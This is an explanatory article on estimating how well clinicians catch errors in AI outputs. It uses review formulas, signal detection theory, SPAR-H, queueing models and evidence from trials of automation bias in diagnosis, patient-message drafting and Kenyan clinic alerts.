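A single repair rate suits renewals, where a rejected dose has many possible replacements. It fails for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy, because rejecting an answer always switches it to the other one, which corrects a wrong answer but makes a right answer wrong. The final error rate becomes *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, and review breaks even when *e* equals *f* / (*c* + *f*). With *c* at 60% and *f* at 5%, the break-even point is 7.7%, more than eight times the figure for renewals.

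Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, model this kind of decision in more detail. A person first reaches their own answer, which is correct with probability *p*. If the AI agrees, they keep it. If the AI disagrees, they switch with probability *H* when the AI is right and *F* when it is wrong. In the terms used here,

*c* = *p*(1 − *F*) and *f* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *H*).

A low catch rate can therefore come from a low *p* (not knowing the answer) or a high *F* (giving way to the AI).

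Across 10 datasets, including skin cancer and colonoscopy, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct advice that contradicted their own answer 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. For a hypothetical clinician who is right 80% of the time alone, those averages give a *c* of 64% and an *f* of 13%. The break-even point is then an AI error rate of 17%, below which the AI would do better without this clinician, though a real clinic would need its own figures.

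### Separating judgement from caution

The catch rate and false rejection rate usually move together. A physician who decides to be more suspicious will catch more wrong proposals and also reject more correct ones. Signal detection theory explains the link. It assumes that each proposal arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that wrong proposals arouse more on average. Because evidence is noisy, some correct proposals arouse more suspicion than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects any proposal that arouses more suspicion than a chosen level, called the criterion.

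In the simplest version, suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct proposals and one for wrong ones. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime") and represents the ability to tell right from wrong. If *z* converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve, then

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*) and criterion = −½[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)].

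A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive criterion means the clinician is reluctant to reject proposals. For the renewing physician, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 1.9 and her criterion is about 0.7. She can tell wrong proposals from right ones fairly well but needs a lot of evidence before she rejects one.

The clinic can now estimate the effect of asking her to be more or less cautious without giving her better information. In the table below, *e* stays at 5% and *r* at 90%.

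| Reviewer | *f* | *c* | Proposals rejected per 1,000 | Final errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant to reject | 1% | 33% | 26 | 36 |
| As now | 5% | 60% | 78 | 28 |
| More suspicious | 10% | 73% | 132 | 27 |
| Very suspicious | 20% | 85% | 233 | 31 |
| As now, but with *d′* raised to 2.5 | 5% | 80% | 88 | 19 |

Asking the clinician to be more suspicious prevents about one error for 54 more rejections, and past a certain point it makes the results worse. Giving the clinician better information helps far more. In the renewal clinic, for example, the potassium result could appear next to the proposal instead of only in the chart.

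Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using this theory to study whether overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives a practical reason to adopt it, because two interface designs can produce equal accuracy but lead people to demand different amounts of evidence. The designs would look equivalent in a trial that compared only accuracy, though one might cause more missed errors and the other more needless rejections.

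Some evidence suggests that the theory predicts real behaviour. Berger and colleagues used it to compare ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which one person answers without seeing the AI's answer and a second person settles any disagreement between the two. Their model correctly predicted which arrangement would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. They also concluded that people were both not good enough at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take any.

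But a reviewer's *d′* can depend on which AI model they are checking. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked face matches proposed by four commercial algorithms. They recognised true matches from all four about equally well. With one algorithm, though, they accepted many more false matches when it was set to let more through, and they applied a less conservative criterion to its pairs. A clinic that replaces its AI model should expect to measure *c* and *f* again, even if the new model has the same error rate, because its mistakes may be harder to spot.

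### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers face a harder version of the problem because they have to estimate how often an operator will fail in an emergency that may never have happened. Human reliability analysis starts with a base error probability for a type of task and multiplies it by factors for the conditions under which the task is done. Aviation has its own versions of this method. *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* presents one, and cites an estimate that human error contributes to more than 60% of flight accidents.

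SPAR-H, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, is among the easiest to apply. Its formula is

HEP = NHEP × PSF₁ × PSF₂ × … × PSF₈,

where HEP is the human error probability and NHEP the "nominal" probability under ordinary conditions. The method sets NHEP at 0.01 for tasks that involve working out what is going on, which it calls diagnosis, and at 0.001 for simply carrying out an action. The eight performance shaping factors (PSFs) are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including the interface), fitness for duty and work processes. A factor of 1 means ordinary conditions, higher values make an error more likely, and some factors can fall below 1 when conditions are good.

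Checking a renewal is closest to a diagnosis task, so NHEP is 0.01. If the physician has barely enough time (×10) and is under high stress (×2), the chance that she misses a wrong proposal is

0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20,

which implies a catch rate of 80%. Suppose the screen is also poor (×10). The product is now 2, which cannot be a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors. If *M* is the product of the factors, here 200, then

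HEP = NHEP × *M* / [NHEP × (*M* − 1) + 1] = 2 / 2.99 = 0.67,

and the catch rate falls to 33%.

These results look more exact than they are. Boring and Blackman, from the same laboratory, acknowledge that the method's main source documents leave the origin of the multipliers unclear. In *Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR‐H*, Liu and Li (2014) measured errors in a simulated plant task and found that people made more of them than SPAR-H predicted under various combinations of conditions. They also found that the effect of complexity depended on how much time and experience people had, which simple multiplication does not account for.

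Analysts using these methods also disagree. In one set of comparisons with US nuclear simulator exercises, different teams' estimates for the same action typically differed by a factor of 10 to 30, and most estimates for the hardest actions were too low. The US nuclear regulator's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, breaks an action down into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. How to combine the factors that affect performance is still unsettled, and the regulator has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the way IDHEAS-ECA combines them.

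The numbers are also hard to transfer to a clinic. With every factor at its ordinary value, SPAR-H implies that a reviewer catches 99% of wrong proposals, which is hard to believe of a physician clicking through a queue. The base rate describes trained operators with written procedures, but many clinical judgements have no procedure that settles the answer. None of the eight factors represents a plausible but wrong suggestion from an AI, so the analyst has to put automation bias under "ergonomics", where it fits poorly, or leave it out. The calculation also gives only a miss rate, so a clinic that wants *f* has to treat the rejection of a correct proposal as a separate error with its own base rate.

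In *On the application of Human Reliability Analysis in healthcare*, Sujan, Embrey and Huang (2020) are more hopeful, though they too think the techniques may need adapting. They point to the poor reliability of many healthcare processes, the variability of clinical work and the part patients play, and they want clinicians to own the analysis. Healthcare researchers have applied a related method, HEART, to well-defined tasks. *Estimating the impact of label design*, for example, uses it to study errors in giving drugs. HEART seems better suited to such tasks than to judging whether an 84-year-old should stay on her tablets. For a reviewer of AI output, the multipliers are most useful as a checklist and a rough ranking of which conditions to fix first.

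### Models fitted to individual clinicians

A hospital with enough records can instead use past decisions to estimate how each clinician behaves. The best example is a study that involves no AI, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021). It examined why some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more often than others, using 4.66 million emergency chest X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists in the US Veterans Health Administration.

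The radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If all the radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases, so some must have been worse at telling which patients had the disease. Chan and colleagues then fitted a model much like signal detection theory, with a separate skill level and threshold for each radiologist. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

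The model also suggests that thresholds can reflect sensible choices. On average, radiologists behaved as if a missed pneumonia was 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Given that preference, a less skilled radiologist is right to diagnose more patients, and requiring all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could make patients worse off. Similarly, a clinic that told all its physicians to reject 8% of renewal proposals might harm patients whose physicians have good reason to reject more, and it wouldn't reduce differences in skill.

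Such a model depends on how patients are assigned to clinicians. Radiologists at the Veterans Health Administration usually read whatever arrived while they were on call, so Chan and colleagues could treat the assignment as nearly random. But if Dr A in the renewal clinic takes all the patients with kidney disease, her high rejection rate may be due more to their condition than to how strict she is. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* addresses a similar problem by separating doctors' tendency to order scans from differences in how much their patients stand to benefit.

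Outcomes are also only partly visible. Chan and colleagues could identify a missed pneumonia when the patient came back within 10 days, but once a patient had received antibiotics, they often could not tell whether the diagnosis had been right. The renewal clinic will likewise hear about some of the bad orders that got through but seldom learn whether a rejected proposal would have been fine. It can therefore learn more from its records about misses than about false rejections, unless somebody independently checks a sample of the rejected proposals.

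Adding AI to a fitted model means describing how the AI changes each person's usual decision. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who see a risk score, giving each judge a default decision rule that applies without the score and a term for automation bias at the moment of each decision. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) uses such a model to estimate how likely a particular expert is to accept a piece of advice, so that the AI can withhold advice that is likely to make the final decision worse.

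*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives another reason why advice can hurt a skilled person. If the physician and the AI used the same chart and she treats its agreement as independent confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice. When the overlap is large enough, either the physician alone or the AI alone is a better choice than the assisted physician in this framework, depending on how good the AI is. Fitting the model requires knowing how much information the two share, which ordinary approval records don't contain.

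### What each model needs

| Purpose | Suitable model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors in a workflow that will stay much as it is | Review formula with *c*, *f* and *r* | Hundreds of outputs known to be wrong, a sample of correct ones, and the final result of each rejection |
| Compare screens, or predict the effect of asking for more caution | Signal detection theory | Similar counts for each screen; ratings of how sure reviewers are make the estimates more informative |
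| Rank hazards before anyone has built the workflow | SPAR-H or a similar method | A description of the task and conditions; no local cases |
| Find out who needs training, or match cases to people | Fitted individual model | At least hundreds of cases per clinician, preferably assigned almost at random, with later outcomes |

The number of wrong outputs limits how precisely most of these models can be estimated, and a good agent produces few of them. If the physician catches 30 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side of the estimate takes roughly 370 wrong outputs, which means 7,400 proposals if the AI errs 5% of the time, or 37,000 if it errs 1% of the time.

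Estimates for individual physicians are less certain because each rests on fewer cases. If five physicians share the original 1,000 proposals, each will see about 10 wrong ones, and a physician who catches 6 of those could have a true catch rate from 31% to 83%. Chan and colleagues set a minimum of 100 X-rays per radiologist, but they could learn what was typical from thousands of radiologists. A small clinic can improve its estimates a little by pulling each physician's towards the group average, more strongly for those with fewer cases, but it should not use the results to rank five colleagues.

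For a new renewal service, it probably makes sense to look for bad working conditions first, using the SPAR-H factors, and then run the review formula with a wide range of guesses for *c*, *f* and *r*. If the service looks acceptable only when *c* is above 90%, the clinic knows to measure *c* before using the agent with patients.

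## Measuring how clinicians respond to right and wrong AI output

To estimate *c*, *f* and *r*, researchers need to know whether each AI output was right, what the clinician did with it and whether the final result was right. They also need to include both right and wrong outputs. If every output in a test is wrong, a physician who rejects everything gets a perfect catch rate, and researchers can't tell how much correct work she would have spoiled.

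*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters to measure responses to both right and wrong advice. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photographs and specifications agreed. When the screen showed that they agreed, participants followed both right and wrong advice more often, so *f* and *c* both fell. Measuring only how often people accepted right advice would have made the display look like a success.

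Experiments also differ in when they show people the AI's advice, which can affect how people respond to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, people answered alone before they saw the advice, which shows directly whose minds it changed. But a physician who has already chosen an answer may treat advice differently, and the renewing physician in the invented clinic never answers alone first. Four experiments showed the advice from the start, as an approval screen does. Researchers who use this design need a comparison group without AI to work out what the advice changed, and Berger and colleagues used one for some of their datasets. Only two of the 22 experiments used people who knew the subject or the AI, so most of this literature provides little evidence about clinicians.

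To establish which outputs are wrong, researchers can plant errors or ask experts to judge real outputs afterwards. Planting errors lets researchers know for certain which outputs are wrong, but the errors may not resemble the mistakes an AI makes. Real mistakes are more relevant, but experts often disagree about what counts as one.

### Planted errors in diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, all six recommendations were sound. For the other half, three contained errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted. Physicians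 with only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

That average understates the effect of a flawed recommendation, because the advice contained errors in only three of the planted-error group's six cases. If those physicians did as well as their colleagues on the other three, they must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones, a drop of 23 points. The drop was probably larger among those who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

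However, the score is not a catch rate, because a physician who copied a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT could still earn points for ordering sensible tests. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, their top diagnosis and the next steps they proposed. Accuracy on the top diagnosis alone is closer to what a modeller needs. It was 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with planted errors, which again implies about 62% on the flawed cases. That figure is a rough estimate of *cr* in the review formula, the share of wrong outputs that end in a correct result.

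The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but the design can't establish how much of the gap it explains, because neither group worked without AI. The flawed advice may have misled physicians, but they also lacked the help the other group got. If they would have diagnosed 62% of these cases correctly on their own, the errors did them no harm. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

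In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 physicians who had also trained in using AI. This time all the physicians could see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation, based on how confident three language models from different families rated themselves in it. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the signal was red when the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green when all three were completely confident, and orange otherwise.

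Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be trivial or nearly as large as the loss in the trial of 44 physicians. A modeller can't tell from the overall score whether the cues raised *c*, lowered *f* or prompted people to write better lists of evidence. A red signal might well lead a physician to reject a sound recommendation. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, so the three models may have detected them more easily than they would detect ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which the other models probably share.

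Clinicians' responses to AI output are easier to measure when each case has one right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard risk categories. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists got 79.7% of mammograms right after a correct suggestion and 19.8% after a wrong one. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

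Anyone who gives a wrong answer after a correct suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so *f* was about 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 18% for very experienced ones. The share of wrong suggestions that readers corrected, *cr*, was about 20% for the inexperienced group and 46% for the very experienced group. Because *cr* varied much more with experience than *f* did, a clinic with both junior and senior reviewers would need a separate *c* for each group but might be able to use one *f* for both.

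### Errors in drafted messages

In an experiment closer to everyday office work, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of them. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

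According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and only one physician corrected all four errors. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, which puts *c* at about a third. Only five physicians noticed the ketoacidosis, the most dangerous error, so they caught it no more often than the others.

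The figures also show that counting edits overstates how often physicians catch errors. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so 11 to 13 must have changed something, but only five to seven fixed the error. A clinic that counted every edit as a catch would put *c* at 55% to 65%, whereas counting only edits that dealt with the error gives 25% to 35%.

Both counts give the same number of surviving errors if the clinic uses the same count for *c* and *r*, because that number depends on *c* multiplied by *r*. With the broad count, about half of the edited drafts end up right, so *r* is about 50%. With the narrow count, every catch is already a repair, so *r* is 100%. If the clinic took *c* from the broad count but assumed that every catch was a repair, it would underestimate the surviving errors. The broad count also makes it inaccurate to use one repair rate for all edits,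 since a physician who rewords a correct draft will nearly always leave it correct. For drafted text, it is therefore simpler to count an edit to a wrong draft as a catch only if it addresses the error, and an edit to a correct draft as a false rejection only if it makes the draft worse.

Treating the 80 decisions about faulty drafts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for *c* of roughly 24% to 44%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same 20 people made all the decisions and the drafts contained only four mistakes. Four other mistakes might have produced a very different catch rate, and recruiting more physicians would not have reduced that uncertainty.

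The physicians' opinions of the drafts would have revealed little of this, since 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Raees and Papangelis warn that trust ratings are no substitute for observing what people accept and reject.

### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, the AI reviews the clinician's work instead of drafting it. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. While they fill in the health record, a tool called AI Consult checks it in the background and shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but do not have to act on it.

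Doing nothing has opposite effects in the two workflows. A hurried physician in the message experiment who pressed "send" accepted the AI's text, whereas a hurried clinical officer who dismisses an alert keeps their own plan. The same haste will therefore look like automation bias in one study and under-reliance in the other, so a modeller should record what happens by default before applying a response rate from one workflow to another.

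*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult in which expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The physicians thought that 71.6% of the decisions to ignore an alert were unjustified.

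Those totals combine responses to good and bad advice. The trial's flow diagram separates them.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 (26%) | 234 (47%) | 130 (26%) | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 (12%) | 298 (70%) | 76 (18%) | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) | 40 |
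| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 (19%) | 14 (45%) | 11 (35%) | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 (27%) | 2 (18%) | 6 (55%) | 11 |

Clinicians ignored or only partly followed 738 of the 918 good alerts, so under-reliance was 80%. If only outright refusals count as rejections, *f* is 22%. Clinicians refused 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts, so *c* is 40%, or 79% if partial following also counts as a catch. The choice also affects *d′*, which measures how well clinicians tell good advice from bad. It is about 0.5, a weak ability, if only refusals count as rejections, and about zero if partial following counts too.

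Neither rule is quite right, because a clinician who partly followed an unsafe alert may have adopted the harmful part or left it out. A better model would treat partial following as a separate response. The panel accepted only 86 of the 573 decisions to partly follow the advice (15%) as justified, compared with 180 of the 195 decisions to follow it in full (92%) and 18 of the 232 refusals (8%). But some of the decisions it rejected may have been sensible, because clinicians can have reasons that aren't in the record, such as a patient who cannot pay for the recommended test.

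The estimate of *c* comes from only 42 unsafe alerts, so the 95% confidence interval for outright refusals is about 27% to 56%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports an earlier review of the tool in use, which produced a similar figure. Physicians examined 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. The final notes contained 67 such recommendations, which puts *c* at about 42%. Some clinicians might have written the same harmful recommendation without the AI, so the 67 may not all be cases of deference.

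### When experts disagree about what is wrong

Penda's own quality team had also audited the version of AI Consult in use in 2024. The team rated 99 outputs and found none unsafe, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). At the rate in the later safety review, about eight would have been unsafe. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

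Even reviewers with the same instructions disagree. When Korom and colleagues had pairs of physicians rate the same visits for errors, the physicians' agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Small labelling mistakes can badly distort an estimate of *c* when wrong outputs are rare. In the earlier example, 50 of the renewal agent's 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the physician rejects 30 of them and 5% of the correct ones. Suppose an expert panel correctly identifies all 50 but also labels 5% of the correct proposals as wrong. The clinic would then count about 97 wrong proposals. The physician rejected 30 real errors and two or three mislabelled proposals, so her catch rate would appear to be 33% instead of 60%. At least two experts should therefore check every output labelled wrong, without knowing what the clinician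 did with it.

### What happened to the patients

AI Consult did not measurably improve patients' health. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned transfer to higher-level care and missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

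The crude figures lean slightly against AI Consult and the adjusted figures lean in its favour, probably because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If patients at some clinics are more likely to fail treatment whoever sees them, the crude comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. This is a good reason to prefer the adjusted figure, but the result is still null and doesn't show a benefit.

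The study by Korom and colleagues, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, was more encouraging. It covered 39,849 visits to Penda in early 2025. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the records of clinicians who had AI Consult. These physicians did not know which group a record came from, so their disagreements would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Some of the improvement may be better note-taking, since the tool comments on what clinicians write.

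The two results are compatible, since both studies found better records and neither showed better outcomes for patients. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes.

A model that counts each prevented error as a prevented harm would greatly exaggerate the tool's benefit to patients. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one treatment error in every 14 visits, or about 72 per 1,000. The trial's best estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. On those numbers, the tool prevents roughly 14 errors for each treatment failure it avoids. The ratio may be much higher, since the trial is also compatible with no benefit.

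How clinicians respond also depends on how the clinic is run. In the first month of Penda's 2025 rollout, clinicians who could see the alerts ended nearly as many visits with an unresolved red alert as those who couldn't. The tool ran silently for the comparison group so that Penda could see what clinicians did without it. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late. Penda then coached them to document during the visit and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

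The trial added no such incentives, and Agweyu and colleagues think uneven use may have diluted the tool's effect. The groups may also have differed less than intended, because the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. Some clinicians in the trial's control group may have been using AI Consult the week before, and Korom and colleagues had found that users gradually learned to avoid triggering red alerts.

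### Using these figures in a model

None of these numbers should go into a renewal clinic's model unchanged. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting, which probably helped them catch errors. They also had no chart to search and no patient to telephone, which probably made errors harder to catch. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Errors were also far more common than most clinics would tolerate. Half the recommendations in the planted-error cases were wrong, as were 22% of the drafted messages and 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first 10. The modeller can use the clinic's own *e*, but *c* and *f* may not carry over to a clinic where errors are rare.

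The AI models are also old. AI Consult and the trial of 44 physicians used GPT-4o. A newer model will make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be more plausible, so a catch rate measured on GPT-4o could overstate how often clinicians would catch a newer model's mistakes.

The clinic would do better to run its own small study before the agent handles real requests. It could take 200 past requests for which two pharmacists agreed on the right answer. Each of five physicians would see 20 with a wrong proposal, 140 with a correct one and 40 with none. The sets would rotate so that a request shown to one physician with a wrong proposal is shown to another with no proposal. This separates errors caused by hard cases from errors caused by misleading advice, which the trials in Pakistan could not do. If each physician sees a different 20 wrong proposals, the study tests 100 of them instead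 of 20. It would estimate the group's *c* to within about 10 percentage points and an *f* of 5% to within about 2 points. The clinic should also record whether each physician opened the chart, what they changed and what order they finally wrote, since *r* depends on the final order.

Until then, the published results suggest trying *cr* values from about 20% to 60%. No study here found that clinicians caught close to 90% of errors.

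| Study | What a modeller can estimate | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*: 44 physicians | *cr* of about 62%, if sound cases were unaffected | Composite score; no group without AI; half of one group's cases flawed |
| Qazi and colleagues: 72 physicians | Effect of warning cues on overall performance, +7.6 points | Does not separate *c* from *f*; two cues tested together |
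| Dratsch and colleagues: 27 radiologists | *f* of 18–20%; *cr* of 20–46%, depending on experience | Simulated AI; 12 wrong suggestions |
| Biro and colleagues: 20 physicians, 18 messages | *c* of about 33%, counting only edits that dealt with the error | Four errors; *f* requires a judgement on each edit to the 14 sound drafts |
| *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*: 1,469 records | *c* of about 42% for harmful advice | Clinicians might have made some of the same errors unaided |
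| Korom and colleagues: 39,849 visits | Change in documented errors; effect of coaching on response to alerts | Low agreement between raters; no direct *c* or *f* |
| Agweyu and colleagues: 1,000 red alerts and 9,347 patients | *c* of 40–79% and *f* of 22–80%, depending on how partial following counts; effect on treatment failure | 42 unsafe alerts; red alerts only; too few failures to detect a modest effect |

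## Accounting for workload, time and attention

The review formula predicts as many errors for a physician with 12 minutes per case as for one with 40 seconds and a full waiting room, if the modeller uses the same rates for both. A better model must calculate how much time each proposal gets, which depends on how many other proposals are waiting.

### A reviewer with a queue

Queueing theory treats anyone who handles cases one at a time as a server. If cases arrive at an average rate of *λ* an hour and the reviewer can finish *μ* an hour, the mean time from a case's arrival to the decision is

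*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

Suppose the renewing physician needs two minutes for each proposal, so *μ* is 30 an hour. With 24 arrivals an hour, *W* is 10 minutes, including the two-minute review. With 28 it is 30 minutes, and with 29 it is 60. At 30 or more, the queue never reaches a steady state. At 24 arrivals an hour she is idle 20% of the time, and this spare time keeps the queue short, so a manager who filled it with more work would make proposals wait longer.

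The formula assumes a single reviewer who does nothing else and never changes pace. It also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and that the rates hold long enough for the queue to settle. Few clinics meet all these conditions, and interruptions alone can make the estimate much too low. If phone calls take 10 minutes of every hour, the physician can finish about 25 reviews instead of 30, and with 24 arrivals the mean time rises from 10 minutes to roughly an hour.

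Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows any spread of review times:

mean wait before review = [*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *v*) / 2] × mean review time,

where *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy and *v* is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. Setting *v* to 1 gives the simple formula. Now suppose that 95% of reviews take one minute and the other 5% take 21 minutes because the physician has to phone the patient. The mean is still two minutes, but *v* is 4.75. With 24 arrivals an hour, the mean time to a decision is 25 minutes instead of 10.

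The spread of task times matters with AI because a missed error can create a long job later. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and has to be fixed later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but tasks wait longer than they would without AI unless the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time when working by hand. These numbers are illustrative, not workplace measurements.

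### What reviewers do when the queue grows

The physician can shorten a queue by working less carefully. With 28 arrivals an hour, cutting each review from two minutes to one reduces the mean time to a decision from 30 minutes to under two. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the rule that the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the reviewer time available. Reviewing 240 proposals a day at two minutes each takes eight hours. A physician with two hours can review a quarter of them properly or give each one 30 seconds.

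She might instead approve the whole list at the end of the day. The queueing formula then no longer applies, because each proposal waits until then no matter how fast she works.

She might also check only the proposals that look risky. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, because a reviewer should check a draft only if the expected loss that checking prevents exceeds the loss from delaying everything else in the queue. A longer queue increases the harm from delay, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts. In one of their examples, risky drafts became more common, which added to the congestion and raised the threshold for checking from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers would then let through a draft with a 25% chance of error, even though they were neither tired nor biased.

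*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like habituation than well-founded trust, though some of the reduced effort may have been reasonable. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) warns that asking clinicians to review every message from an AI coaching service would be impractical and cause errors through fatigue.

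To include shorter reviews in a model, a clinic needs a curve relating *c* to time. A common choice assumes that early minutes find the easy errors and later ones find fewer. Suppose the renewing physician could never spot more than 80% of wrong proposals from what is on her screen, and that each minute she finds half of those she has yet to find. After *t* minutes,

*c* = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5*ᵗ*),

which is 60% for two minutes, 40% for one and 23% for 30 seconds. The numbers are invented, but a clinic could fit its own by timing reviewers at two or three different speeds.

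### How much checking is worth the time

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asks how long a sensible reviewer would spend checking. The title comes from an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

In the model, an error takes *κ* minutes to find on average if there is one. Repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs somebody *L* minutes later. A reviewer who knows the AI error rate and wants to minimise total time should check for

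*κ* ln(*e* / *e*†) minutes, where *e*† = *κ* / (*L* − *R*),

and should not check at all if *e* is below *e*†. With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 lost if it escapes, *e*† is about 0.85%.

Above that threshold, the share of outputs still wrong after review is *e*†, whatever the AI error rate. A better AI therefore saves time but does not reduce the errors that get through, until it is good enough to use unchecked. The catch rate is *c* = 1 − *e*†/*e*.

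| AI error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |

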